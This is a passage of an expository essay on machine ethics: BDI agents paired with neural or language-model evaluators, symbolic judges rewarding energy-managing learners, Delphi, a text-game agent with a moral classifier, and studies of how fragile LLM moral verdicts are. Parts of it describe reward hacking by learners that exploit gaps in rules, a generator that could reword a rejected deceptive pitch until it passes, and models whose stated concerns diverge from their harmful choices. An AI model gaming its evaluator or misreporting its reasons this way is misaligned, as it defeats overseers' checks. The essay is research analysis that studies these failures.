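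People can also make mistakes in the formula. Under the first law, if the robot chooses task 1, task 2 must not be better for the human. One version of the paper swaps the two tasks, so the robot may not choose task 1 if task 1 is better for the human. This must be a misprint, since the explanation in the text has them in the right order. But a model checker would test whichever formula it received, so somebody has to confirm that the formula matches the law.

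### Twenty bad options

Suppose a network wrongly passes 5% of bad options, and its errors are independent of one another. This sounds fairly reliable, but a BDI agent often considers many options before it acts. The probability that the network rejects all of n bad options is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Bad options | Probability that at least one gets through |
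|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

What the agent does next depends on its goals. Suppose a seller has a few honest ways to present a kettle and twenty deceptive ones, all more profitable than any honest one. The seller picks the most profitable presentation that the network allows. Even if the network correctly rejects 95% of deceptive presentations, at least one of the twenty will get through 64% of the time, and the seller will use it to deceive the buyer. The model checker would find no error, because the seller never uses a presentation that the network has rejected.

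The assumption of independence matters because the probability stays at 5% if the twenty presentations are so similar that the network passes either all of them or none. A real network's errors probably fall between these cases, since it may miss several deceptions for the same reason and judge others separately. The errors also don't average out over time if the network doesn't change, because a seller that has found a deception the network allows can use it on every customer who comes in for the same kettle.

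A traditional BDI agent's plan library reduces the risk by limiting the number of options, and programmers can inspect its few plans for each goal in advance. Newer agents often lack this protection. In 51 of the 62 papers on planning in Agiollo and Omicini's survey, the agent generates plans, and in many of those papers it does so with a large language model, a neural network trained on text. A generator that proposes a hundred plans instead of five gives the evaluator twenty times as many chances to make a mistake.

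A more accurate evaluator also helps, but it would have to be much more accurate. To keep the chance of passing at least one of twenty bad options down to 5%, the network could wrongly pass only about 0.26% of bad options. Two networks that both have to approve an option would achieve this if each wrongly passed 5% of bad options and their errors were independent. But networks trained on the same labels are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The second network would also block more good options. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them independently, the pair rejects 19%.

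### Abstaining and asking a person

An evaluator could return "unsure" instead of classifying an option when its output is close to the boundary, for example between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or when the option is unlike anything in its training data. If this caught four out of five of the bad options it would otherwise pass, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and the probability that at least one of twenty gets through would fall from 64% to 18%. But neural networks can be confident and wrong, as Agiollo and Omicini point out, and an agent that searches for profitable options may find those on which the network is confidently wrong.

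The agent could then ask a person about the uncertain options. A shopkeeper who had to judge several presentations for every sale would soon stop reading them carefully, so the seller may do better to ask only about the presentation it has chosen. If the shopkeeper recognises nine out of ten deceptions, the risk falls from 64% to about 6%, with one question per sale. To recognise a deception, the shopkeeper has to see what the seller left out. The question "Describe the kettle as elegant and easy to clean?" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the kettle never switches itself off.

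The agent also has to do something while it waits for an answer. A seller can ask the customer to be patient, and an errand robot can stop at the garden gate. The robot from the arena has no harmless way to wait while someone walks towards the danger. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should intervene when it is unsure, which is an ethical judgement about cases they have not yet seen.

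## BDI agents as judges that train neural learners

In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) use BDI agents to assess the actions a neural learner has taken. The learner then receives these assessments as rewards and learns from them. This reverses the roles in the designs described so far, where a BDI agent acts and an evaluator assesses its options.

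Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, compare this approach with earlier hybrids and argue that an ethical layer like the one on Bremner and colleagues' robot constrains an agent without teaching it anything. They also doubt that a memory of judged cases, like Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's, can handle quantities, because knowing that consuming X units of energy was ethical in one situation doesn't establish whether X + 1 units would be ethical in a similar one. Listing every action is impractical when an agent chooses several quantities at once. If each quantity is in whole watts from 0 to 1,000, an agent has 1,001 options when choosing one quantity and about a billion billion when choosing six.

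### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Unlike in training on labelled cases, nobody tells it what the right action would have been. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that action a will bring in state s, including later rewards. After each action the program updates this estimate:

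Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The constant α sets the step size, and γ sets the weight given to future rewards. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the current estimate for an action is 4. If the action earns no reward but leads to a state whose best estimate is 5, its estimate still rises, to (1 − 0.1) × 4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.05.

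### Sharing energy

The learners manage energy in a simulated neighbourhood. Each one controls a household, an office or a school, which has a battery and produces a little electricity, for instance from solar panels. The buildings share a small local grid with a hydropower plant, and they can also trade with the national grid, whose sources pollute more. In *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023), each learner receives 11 numbers at each step. Eight are the same for every learner, such as the hour and the energy available, and three are private, such as the charge of its battery. The learner then outputs six quantities: how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store, give away, buy and sell.

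The learner contains two self-organizing maps, which are neural networks in which each unit holds a typical example of the input. When a new input arrives, the map finds the unit with the closest example and moves that example and those of neighbouring units slightly towards the input. One map sorts observations into a limited number of states, and the other holds a limited number of actions. A table stores the estimate Q for every pair of state and action.

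To improve its actions, the learner adds random noise to the six quantities before it acts. If the result is better than the stored estimate, the learner moves the action in the map towards the noisy version. The algorithm has two variants, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM. Q-DSOM uses dynamic maps, which are meant to adapt better to change.

### From verdicts to rewards

Each judging agent represents one moral value:

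- security of supply: the residents' comfort needs are met
- affordability: they don't pay too much
- inclusiveness: comfort is similar across buildings
- environmental sustainability: buildings avoid trading with the national grid

The judging agents are simplified versions of the BDI agents of Cointe and colleagues. They keep only the step that compares actions with moral rules, because the learner has already decided what to do. Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), describes how a judging agent turns the learner's observations and six quantities into beliefs, then uses rules to classify each quantity as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid supports environmental sustainability, and buying more violates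 it.

The judging agent then counts its verdicts:

score = moral / (moral + immoral)

If all six verdicts are neutral, the score is 0.5. The learner's reward is the average of the scores from all the judging agents.

Suppose only two judging agents are active, one for affordability and one for the environment. A household can either buy 2,000 watts from the national grid at a cheap night rate, or buy 80 watts at an expensive hour while selling 300 watts from its battery. The 80-watt purchase costs too much but is within the environmental limit. The 300-watt sale earns money but is a large trade with the national grid. The other quantities are neutral. These invented verdicts give the following scores.

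| Action | Affordability | Environment | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 2,000 watts at night | 1/1 = 1 | 0/1 = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buy 80 watts, sell 300 watts | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging gives both actions the same reward, although the first completely fails the environmental test. Using the minimum makes that failure visible. With four judging agents, averaging can give a violation the higher reward, since scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 average 0.75, while four scores of 2/3 average 0.67.

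Taking the minimum of the judging agents' scores can also miss violations. If the environmental rules classify the purchase of 2,000 watts as immoral but the other five quantities as moral, the environmental score is still 5/6, so the violation is largely hidden before the agents' scores are combined. The minimum can also stop the learner from improving. If badly written rules for one value never give more than 0.2, the reward cannot rise above 0.2 however much the learner improves on the other values.

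Chaput therefore also tried drawing one of the scores at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. Scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 then have probabilities of 75%, 17% and 8%. The lowest score is still the most likely to be drawn, but the learner sometimes gets feedback on the other values.

### Judging by argument

A second kind of judging agent in the thesis replaces the rules with arguments for and against an action, some of which attack others. For example, "the agent did not consume too much" counts in a household's favour. "It consumed more than the average" attacks that argument, but "it had been short of energy for several steps" attacks the second argument and so restores the first. The judging agent ignores arguments that don't apply in the current situation, determines which of the rest survive, and computes a score from the surviving arguments for and against the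 action.

Chaput compares several formulas for this score. The simplest, pros / (pros + cons), gives 1 to an action with no cons whether it has three pros or four, so the learner gets no signal that four is better. Another starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by a fixed amount for each argument. With four possible pros, three give 0.875 and all four give 1.

The rule-based judging agents have the same trouble at their thresholds. Suppose a rule approves of consumption up to 10% above the average, which is 1,000 watts. A household that cuts its consumption from 1,200 to 1,120 watts is doing better, but its reward doesn't change. A numerical reward such as 1,100 minus consumption would rise from −100 to −20. (The thesis prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward overconsumption.)

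### What the learners achieved

Chaput tested the rule-based judging agents in a small neighbourhood of 26 buildings and a medium one of 101, with ten runs of each scenario. In the default condition, all four judging agents were active throughout. Four other conditions each used only one. In the incremental condition, the learners began with only the affordability agent. The environment agent was added after 2,000 steps, the inclusiveness agent after 4,000 and the security of supply agent after 6,000. The decremental condition started with all four and removed the same three at the same intervals, leaving only affordability.

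The learners scored nearly 1 when only affordability or only security of supply counted. Inclusiveness was harder, with a score of about 0.5, but this is hard to interpret because a learner also gets 0.5 when every verdict is neutral. Scores did not differ significantly between the small and the medium neighbourhood (p = 0.74). Chaput takes this as a sign that the method scales, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

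With the argument-based judging agents, the learners scored above 0.9 in every scenario, whichever formulas the agents used. Much of this may be due to the scales. One of the formulas with the highest scores was

score = min(1, (1 + pros) / (1 + cons))

The judging agent gives full marks to an action with three pros and three cons, and to an action with no arguments either way. The scores in these experiments are the rewards this agent gives, so a more lenient agent would raise them even if behaviour stayed the same. A test with a fixed measure, such as the amount of energy bought from the national grid, would be more convincing.

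Chaput describes the work as a proof of concept. He did not tune the learners for the new rewards or compare them with other learning algorithms. The experiments show that a learner can respond to rewards from symbolic judgements, but they do not show that people would approve of its behaviour.

### Letting users settle conflicts

Every way of combining the scores hides some conflicts. The next chapter of the thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, explains that three actions with the same estimate of 0.5 may look interchangeable even though one satisfies two values halfway and each of the others satisfies one value completely and the other not at all. Choosing among them is a moral decision, but a learner with only the combined estimate has no better basis for it than chance.

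In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin give the learner a separate reward for each value. They object to a single reward because it leaves the trade-offs to engineers, makes behaviour harder to explain and cannot follow changing preferences. Their learner discovers actions during its first 10,000 steps, using five sets of weights. One set weights the four values equally, and each of the others gives 90% of the weight to one value.

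A user then sets thresholds, for example at least 80% of the best attainable result for the environment and 50% for well-being. The learner acts on its own if some action meets them; otherwise the situation counts as a dilemma and the user chooses. The program narrows the choice from 45 actions to about four by removing near-duplicates and actions that another action matches or beats on every value. The user also defines a context by setting a lower and an upper bound for each observation, and the learner repeats the chosen action in any later dilemma within those bounds. A household could thus put comfort first in winter and the environment first in summer.

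In a test of 10,000 steps, the user had to define only 42 contexts, most of them near the beginning, but that user was one of the researchers and knew what the bounds meant. The quality of the options is a greater concern. When Chaput and colleagues ran the learner with 20 random sets of preferences, its score for the environment was always around 0.2, so users who care most about the environment may be choosing among actions that all serve it badly. Users who don't care about the environment can set its threshold to zero so that it never causes a dilemma. Chaput's thesis raises the question of whether users should be able to make their agents ignore a moral value, but leaves it open.

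### Readable rules, learned behaviour

When a neural network evaluates options for a BDI agent, people can read the agent's goals and plans, but the moral judgement is in the network's weights. Using BDI agents to train a learner makes the moral rules readable, but the learner's behaviour comes from learned estimates. If a household's owner asks why it bought power at noon, an engineer can see that buying had the highest estimate in that state. The table does not record which rule made the estimate so high, and each estimate mixes the scores from all four judging agents with expected later rewards.

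Separate estimates for each value would make this clearer. Chaput and colleagues prefer a table to a deep network, a neural network with many layers, partly because the table's estimates are easy to look up. In the survey *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents*, Erduran notes that people find the actions of deep reinforcement learners hard to understand. Better judgements may also require more data about people. For example, the argument-based judging agents compare each household with the average, so they need to know what the neighbours consume.

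A BDI agent with a veto can be proven never to carry out an action the evaluator rejects. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that their learners have no such guarantee. A low reward makes a learner less likely to repeat an action, but it comes after the household has already bought its 2,000 watts. Engineers could keep the judging agents running after training and let them veto actions as well. They would then have to decide which verdicts justify a veto, a decision they can avoid when the verdicts are averaged into a score.

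Rules are easier to change with judging agents, because an engineer can lower the limit of 100 watts by editing one line, whereas a neural evaluator needs new labels and retraining. But the learner's behaviour changes only after it has collected enough rewards under the new rule, and if it stopped learning when training ended, the edit has no effect. The reported scores don't show how long the learners take to adjust. The decremental condition is a particularly weak test of this, because it ends with affordability alone, which the learners mastered easily.

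Learners may also engage in reward hacking, earning rewards without doing what the rules' designers intended. Chaput imagines a household that hoards energy at one step and is rewarded for giving it away at the next, so that its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. A list of the active arguments would reveal the pattern, and a designer could add the argument "it hoarded energy at the previous step" to attack the argument that supports the gift. In the thesis, Chaput calls argumentation very effective against reward hacking, but this example is hypothetical, and the repair works only after somebody has noticed the hack.

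Other tricks could leave no noticeable pattern. If each step lasts an hour, a household that buys 100 watts at every step takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day from the national grid, and every purchase complies with the rule. A household that buys 150 watts only once a day breaks the rule, despite taking far less electricity. The first household has found a gap between the rule and its purpose, and a learner that tries thousands of noisy variations is well placed to find such gaps. A project on learners with several objectives is due to end in November 2026 at LIRIS, the Lyon laboratory where Chaput did his doctoral work. LIRIS's summary, *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, warns that these learners' behaviour is highly sensitive to the objective they maximise, and that problems arise when the objective is misspecified or when the user and the agent have different information.

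## Language models as the evaluator

The household that buys 100 watts at every step gets past the judging agents because their rule covers only the size of each purchase. Neural networks with fixed inputs are similarly limited to the factors their designers encoded. A language model can instead take a description of the action in words. An errand robot could submit "cross the neighbour's garden, where a child is asleep in the grass, to fetch a parcel of insulin", even if its designers had never thought of children or insulin.

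Nobody has to define the inputs by hand, and one evaluator can cover gardens, shops and many other settings. But some part of the robot still has to write the description, and the evaluator can't take into account a child whom the description omits. Wording is also a new source of error, because a language model may produce different assessments from two descriptions of the same action, while a network with numerical factors always gives the same output for the same numbers.

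### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, an early evaluator of this kind, and described it in the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Jiang and colleagues started from a version of Google's T5 language model with extra training on common-sense questions, because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. Judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what a live wire does. They then trained the model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

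Delphi responds to context that nobody encoded as a factor. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for the later GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, because its training data came from the same collection as the test. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when the prompt included a few examples, so much of the gap was probably due to its unfamiliarity with the kind of answers the test required.

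Delphi's verdicts could also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to Delphi's website also got racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with about 8,000 statements that a group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, but with only 0.2% when the wording was changed to "should have the right". Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been about whether people have these rights in practice.

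### A conscience for a game player

Whereas Delphi only answered questions, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used a learned moral classifier to steer an agent's actions. The agent played 25 text adventures, where the player types commands such as "open door". Annotators went through over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rated the severity of harmful acts from 1 to 3 (theft is 2, murder is 3). The games often encourage harm, and in walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

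One language model, GPT-2, proposed commands, and Q-learning estimated how many points each would bring. A second language model, trained on examples of common-sense morality, received the word "I" followed by the command, and returned a score f(a) for how immoral the action was. The agent then corrected its estimates:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the situation in the game, and 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which was large enough to rule out nearly every action the classifier flagged.

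| Player | Harm to others per episode | Share of game completed | Harm per percent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| Agent with classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| Agent with the annotations as classifier | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The classifier cut harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) When the annotations replaced the classifier, harm nearly disappeared, so the veto worked and the classifier was the weak part. It had scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and its input didn't include the situation c. The sentence "I take lamp" alone doesn't show whether the lamp belongs to someone else.

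The agents' lack of skill is also a large part of why their total harm was low. On average, they completed less than 4% of a game, and for each percent completed, the agent with the classifier did almost four times as much harm as the human expert.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, researchers could ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict and an explanation without training it on moral examples. Newer tests of agents' values also exist, such as *Agent-ValueBench* (2026).

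### BDI agents that generate their own plans

The game player already used one language model to propose actions and another to judge them. In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) suggest "generative BDI architectures", which keep the BDI reasoning cycle but use generative models for some of its steps. Of the 98 papers in Agiollo and Omicini's survey, 50 use language models in some way. In NatBDI, described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers write plans in restricted English, and a language model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply the conditions for using a plan.

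Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, have the language model write the plans. Their test agent stands on a grid with obstacles, perceives only the cells around it, and has the goal of reaching home but no plan for doing so. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agent looks for a plan that fits its goal. Finding none, it starts the plan generator instead of giving up.
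2. The generator writes a prompt containing the goal, the agent's beliefs and the actions it can perform. Programmers supply explanations in plain English, such as "there is an obstacle in direction north". The prompt also explains what a BDI agent is and what format the answer should have.
3. The language model returns one or more plans, each with a trigger, conditions and steps. It may invent new goals and beliefs, but not new actions.
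4. An ordinary program converts the answer into plans and adds them to the agent's library.
5. The agent carries out a plan whose conditions hold. If home is in a neighbouring cell, it moves there. Otherwise it picks a free direction at random, takes a step and tries again.
6. If a plan contains a subgoal for which the agent has no plan, such as picking a free direction, the agent starts the generator again.

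Ciatto and colleagues ran the agent five times with each of four models. It reached home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, in three with Claude 3.7, in two with DeepSeek V3 and in one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With five runs per model, the ranking is uncertain, and newer models may do better.

The task had no ethical content, but the method could help with a problem in the garden example. If the errand robot can press buttons and speak, a generator could write the missing plan of ringing the neighbour's bell and asking. An evaluator could check each new plan before it enters the library, but it would have to check the plan again whenever the agent applied it to a new object, because generated plans are often general. In Ciatto and colleagues' example, the plans for reaching home work for any object, so a plan approved for finding the front door could later take the robot to the neighbour's medicine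 cabinet.

Ethical tests of BDI agents with language models appear to be rare. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using a simulated market to study language models under economic pressure. In each round, a model reads about a news event, picks a meme and an online community to post it in, and earns points for upvotes. It records its beliefs, desires and intentions with every choice. Some memes are harmful, for instance because they dehumanise a group. When the instructions made survival in the market depend on earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average.

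Here BDI is only an output format, because the same model writes all the fields and no separate program checks its choice against them. Sakib and colleagues did, however, use these records to train a small evaluator model that passes or blocks each choice. It was right in 97.5% of cases from the simulation, compared with 63% to 74% for much larger models without such training. As with Delphi, the specialised model had an advantage because the test resembled its training data. On an outside collection of hateful memes, its accuracy fell to 78%, compared with 50% to 56% for the larger models.

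### The same conflict in other words

A BDI agent that consults a language model has to describe its options in words, so its designers need to know how much the verdict depends on the description. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each conflict, four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote the stories while keeping the conflict the same. A further test changed the instructions instead of the stories.

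| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt repeated | 8.3% |
| Small irrelevant edits to the story | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, verdict inferred from free-form advice | 55.0% |

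Small edits to a story changed no more verdicts than running the same text again. Retelling the story changed many more. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

The 55% for free-form advice partly reflects how the models answer when they are not told to judge. They gave no verdict in 21% of cases, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Sorting such advice into five verdicts is also difficult. Two people who did so independently agreed on only 66% of a sample.

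Verdicts that blamed the other party changed in 9% of the rewritten stories, while verdicts that blamed no one changed in 54%. An evaluator may therefore be fairly dependable on clear wrongs and much less dependable on the cases where an agent most needs help. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt also changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it adds no information about the conflict. A retelling, by contrast, can change what a reader infers about the situation, and people may also judge a story differently when someone else tells it.

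Asking the same question several times would not reveal most of this instability. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row for 96% of the stories, but changed 17% of its verdicts when the point of view changed. An agent would do better to describe an option in several ways and refer it to a person if the verdicts differ.

Programmers could instead standardize the wording with a template, much as Ciatto and colleagues do for beliefs. This would make the verdicts more consistent, but some would depend on which template the programmers chose. If the plan generator writes its own descriptions, it could reword a seller's rejected sales pitch until one version passed.

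### Agreement with people, and with which people

An evaluator that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention recent studies in which language models' moral judgements closely match people's, but object that such studies usually use a single prompt format. On average, two of the models they tested gave the same verdict on 71% of the original stories, so replacing one evaluator with another could change what an agent does even if the rest of its program stayed the same.

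A match with human judges also depends on who the judges are. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi had learned some cultural differences. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. These examples come from one model with mostly American training labels, so they don't show how well current general-purpose models know local customs. Even if a model knew the customs and had high average agreement with people, the designers of a robot that serves guests from several countries would still have to decide whose customs it should follow.

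### Are the written reasons the causes?

Unlike a network with fixed inputs, a language model can write a fluent paragraph when a shopkeeper asks why the seller refused a sale. The paragraph explains the refusal only if the reasons it gives helped produce the verdict.

If a language model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the verdict, because the model generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. Both may still result from the same hidden computation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of the verdicts changed, compared with 8.3% on repetition. The models also blamed everyone or no one more often. Writing an explanation first therefore seems to influence the verdict, but the model may not follow the particular reasons it wrote.

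Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, were not much more consistent. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test. Three of the models showed their deliberations, and 46% of these included some re-checking, such as considering another interpretation. Stories that were re-checked under all three sets of instructions received the same verdict each time in only 38% of cases, compared with 76% for stories that were never re-checked. Visible re-checking is therefore no sign of a reliable verdict, but it probably didn't cause the instability. The models tended to re-check the same stories, which suggests that difficult stories led to both the re-checking and the changed verdicts.

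Sakib and colleagues found that a model's stated concerns can be inconsistent with its choices. They counted how often a model mentioned harm or risk in its belief field when it chose a harmful meme. GPT-5.1 did so every time without pressure but only 43% of the time under pressure, when it also chose harmful memes more often. These percentages match 9 acknowledgements in 9 harmful choices and 6 in 14, so the samples seem to have been small. A larger comparison gave a similar result. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when asked about them on their own, but mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes in the market under pressure.

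In another test, three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They mentioned harm more often, by 13 percentage points on average, but this evidently did not stop them from choosing harmful memes, which they also did more often, by 9 points. Sakib and colleagues counted words from a fixed list, so they could have missed concerns expressed in other words. They also caution that the records show what a model reports, not what it internally recognises. This seriously limits the use of the belief field as a log of the agent's reasons.

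A more direct test would be to change the written reasons and let the model finish its answer. Suppose the explanation includes the statement that the kettle has no automatic switch-off. If deleting that statement never changes the verdict, the engineer has little evidence that the statement affected it.

Jiang and colleagues also built a version of Delphi in which some reasons affect the verdict by design. The program splits an action into parts, has Delphi judge each part and several paraphrases of the whole, and adds judgements from ten hand-written moral principles. It connects these judgements with logical constraints, for example that two paraphrases should get the same verdict. A solver then looks for verdicts that violate the constraints least. In one example, Delphi rates "shooting a bear" negative and "save your child" positive, and the solver rates shooting a bear to save your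 child neutral. An engineer can see which judgements the solver used and change one to test its effect, but the program doesn't explain why Delphi made each judgement.

### Does the BDI structure still add anything?

A language model that can plan and judge could replace both the plan library and the evaluator. One argument for this is that BDI programmers have always found it difficult to anticipate every situation. Ciatto and colleagues mention systems that work without a BDI design. Auto-GPT breaks goals into steps by itself, and Voyager explores the game Minecraft, acquires new skills and stores them for later use.

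Translating a situation into symbolic beliefs can also remove morally relevant details. If a customer mentions that the kettle is for her nearly blind father, a single language model might take this into account, but a BDI agent will lose it if nobody defined a belief for such remarks. A more capable model would make better use of such details, but a separate BDI layer would still limit which ones the agent could use.

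Ricci and colleagues give the best case for the other side. They accept that language models may behave like agents without explicit goals or plans, but deny that this makes the concepts unnecessary. Chemists still use the laws of bonding even though chemical bonds depend on physics. Similarly, people who build and supervise agents think in terms of goals, plans and beliefs, and need an interface in those terms whatever the underlying technology. They could use it to state a goal and its constraints, and to receive a proposed plan and the reasons for it. Ricci and colleagues argue for the need for this interface but leave open how to build it.

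*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) argues that generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules should govern which ones the agent adopts, when it stops and when it reconsiders. For example, the rules can require a person's approval before a goal becomes an intention. An agent consisting only of a language model could receive the same requirement in its prompt, but it might not comply, and a model checker could not prove that it would.

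*Contemporary Agent Technology* raises the question of whether a language model can really believe or desire anything or only simulates doing so. The beliefs of a traditional BDI agent are also just data structures, so this question matters less here than whether the structures control the agent's actions. In the meme market they don't, because a model can write that it wants to avoid harm and then post a harmful meme. In an agent with an enforced veto, a plan that the evaluator rejects doesn't run, whatever the language model writes about it.

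The control argument seems stronger for agents that can do serious harm, but it supports only a BDI structure that a separate program enforces. Enforcing that structure doesn't improve the evaluator's judgements. If the evaluator accepts a deceptive sales pitch because of its wording, the BDI agent will deceive the customer just as a language model on its own would. A fair test of what the structure adds would run the same language model on the same ethical tasks with and without an enforced BDI cycle, for instance in the meme market, and compare how much harm each version does and how many harmless choices it blocks.

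## How well such agents model moral decision making

Comparing harm in the meme market would not show whether an agent decides the way people do, or whether it avoids harm for moral reasons. A shopkeeper might mention every defect only because she fears a fine, which is not a moral reason. If she instead did so after adding up everyone's pleasure on paper, she may have a moral reason, but few people decide that way.

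There is little evidence that hybrids behave acceptably. It consists of one worked example of a sale, a few trials with a robot that had no learned evaluator, and a game-playing agent that did less harm with a learned conscience but was not a BDI agent. Even if hybrids always behaved acceptably, that would not settle the other two claims.

### Two ways to ruin a book

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, use an example that a household robot could face. Spilled bleach is flowing towards five rare books. The robot can push the bleach aside with a mop, but it will then ruin a sixth book. Or the robot can throw the sixth book into the bleach as a dam. Either way, five books survive and one is ruined. Many people find the dam harder to justify because it uses the ruined book as the means of saving the others, whereas with the mop the loss is a side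 effect.

An evaluator that receives only outcomes (books saved, books lost, the owner's displeasure and how long it lasts) gets the same inputs for both acts, so it must return the same score. Training can't change this. If people label the mop permissible (t = 1) and the dam impermissible (t = 0), the total error for an output y is

E = ½(y − 1)² + ½(y − 0)²

which is lowest at y = 0.5. The best the network can do is to sit exactly on the fence for both.

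The BDI agent already has the missing information. In the mop plan, the loss of the sixth book appears only among the agent's beliefs about what will happen, whereas the dam plan includes getting that book into the bleach as a subgoal on the intention stack.

### Do people judge the two differently?

Most experiments on this question use the trolley problem, in which an empty trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander can push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the way. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented all three cases to 70,000 website visitors.

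| Case | Role of the one death | Physical force against the victim | Would sacrifice the one (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | No | 81% |
| Loop | Means, though many people are unsure | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Means | Yes | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign of basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they have no evidence for this inference, and notes that acceptance varied considerably between countries. The percentages may not hold for whole populations, because the visitors had chosen to take part and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young men with a college education.

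Support falls by 9 points from Switch to Loop and by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge, so most of the drop occurs when pushing is introduced. A cleaner comparison adds a boulder behind the man on the loop. The boulder would have stopped the trolley anyway, so his death becomes a side effect. In two early studies, adding the boulder raised the share who found the sacrifice permissible from 48% to 62% and from 56% to 72%. Two later studies found no difference (89% with and without the boulder in one, and 77% in the other).

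Feltz and May pooled 101 studies, with 24,058 participants in total, that compared judgments of harm as a means with judgments of harm as a side effect. Where each participant rated both kinds of case on a scale, the ratings differed on average by 0.71 standard deviations if the harm as a means also involved personal contact, and by 0.24 if it didn't. Feltz and May conclude that the effect without personal contact is small but real, and that the studies that didn't find it probably had too few participants.

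An evaluator that assesses only outcomes therefore leaves out something people respond to, though it may not leave out much in a case like the bleach, which involves no physical contact between people. This finding is about what people do, so a utilitarian can accept it and still say that the evaluator is right where people disagree with it.

The experiments support the BDI half of the hybrid more than they support the evaluator. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgement mainly through a nonmoral judgement about what the person intended. A hybrid could work in the same order, since the agent keeps a nonmoral record of its intentions that the evaluator could read before judging. Most designs so far do not use this record.

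### Giving the evaluator the agent's intentions

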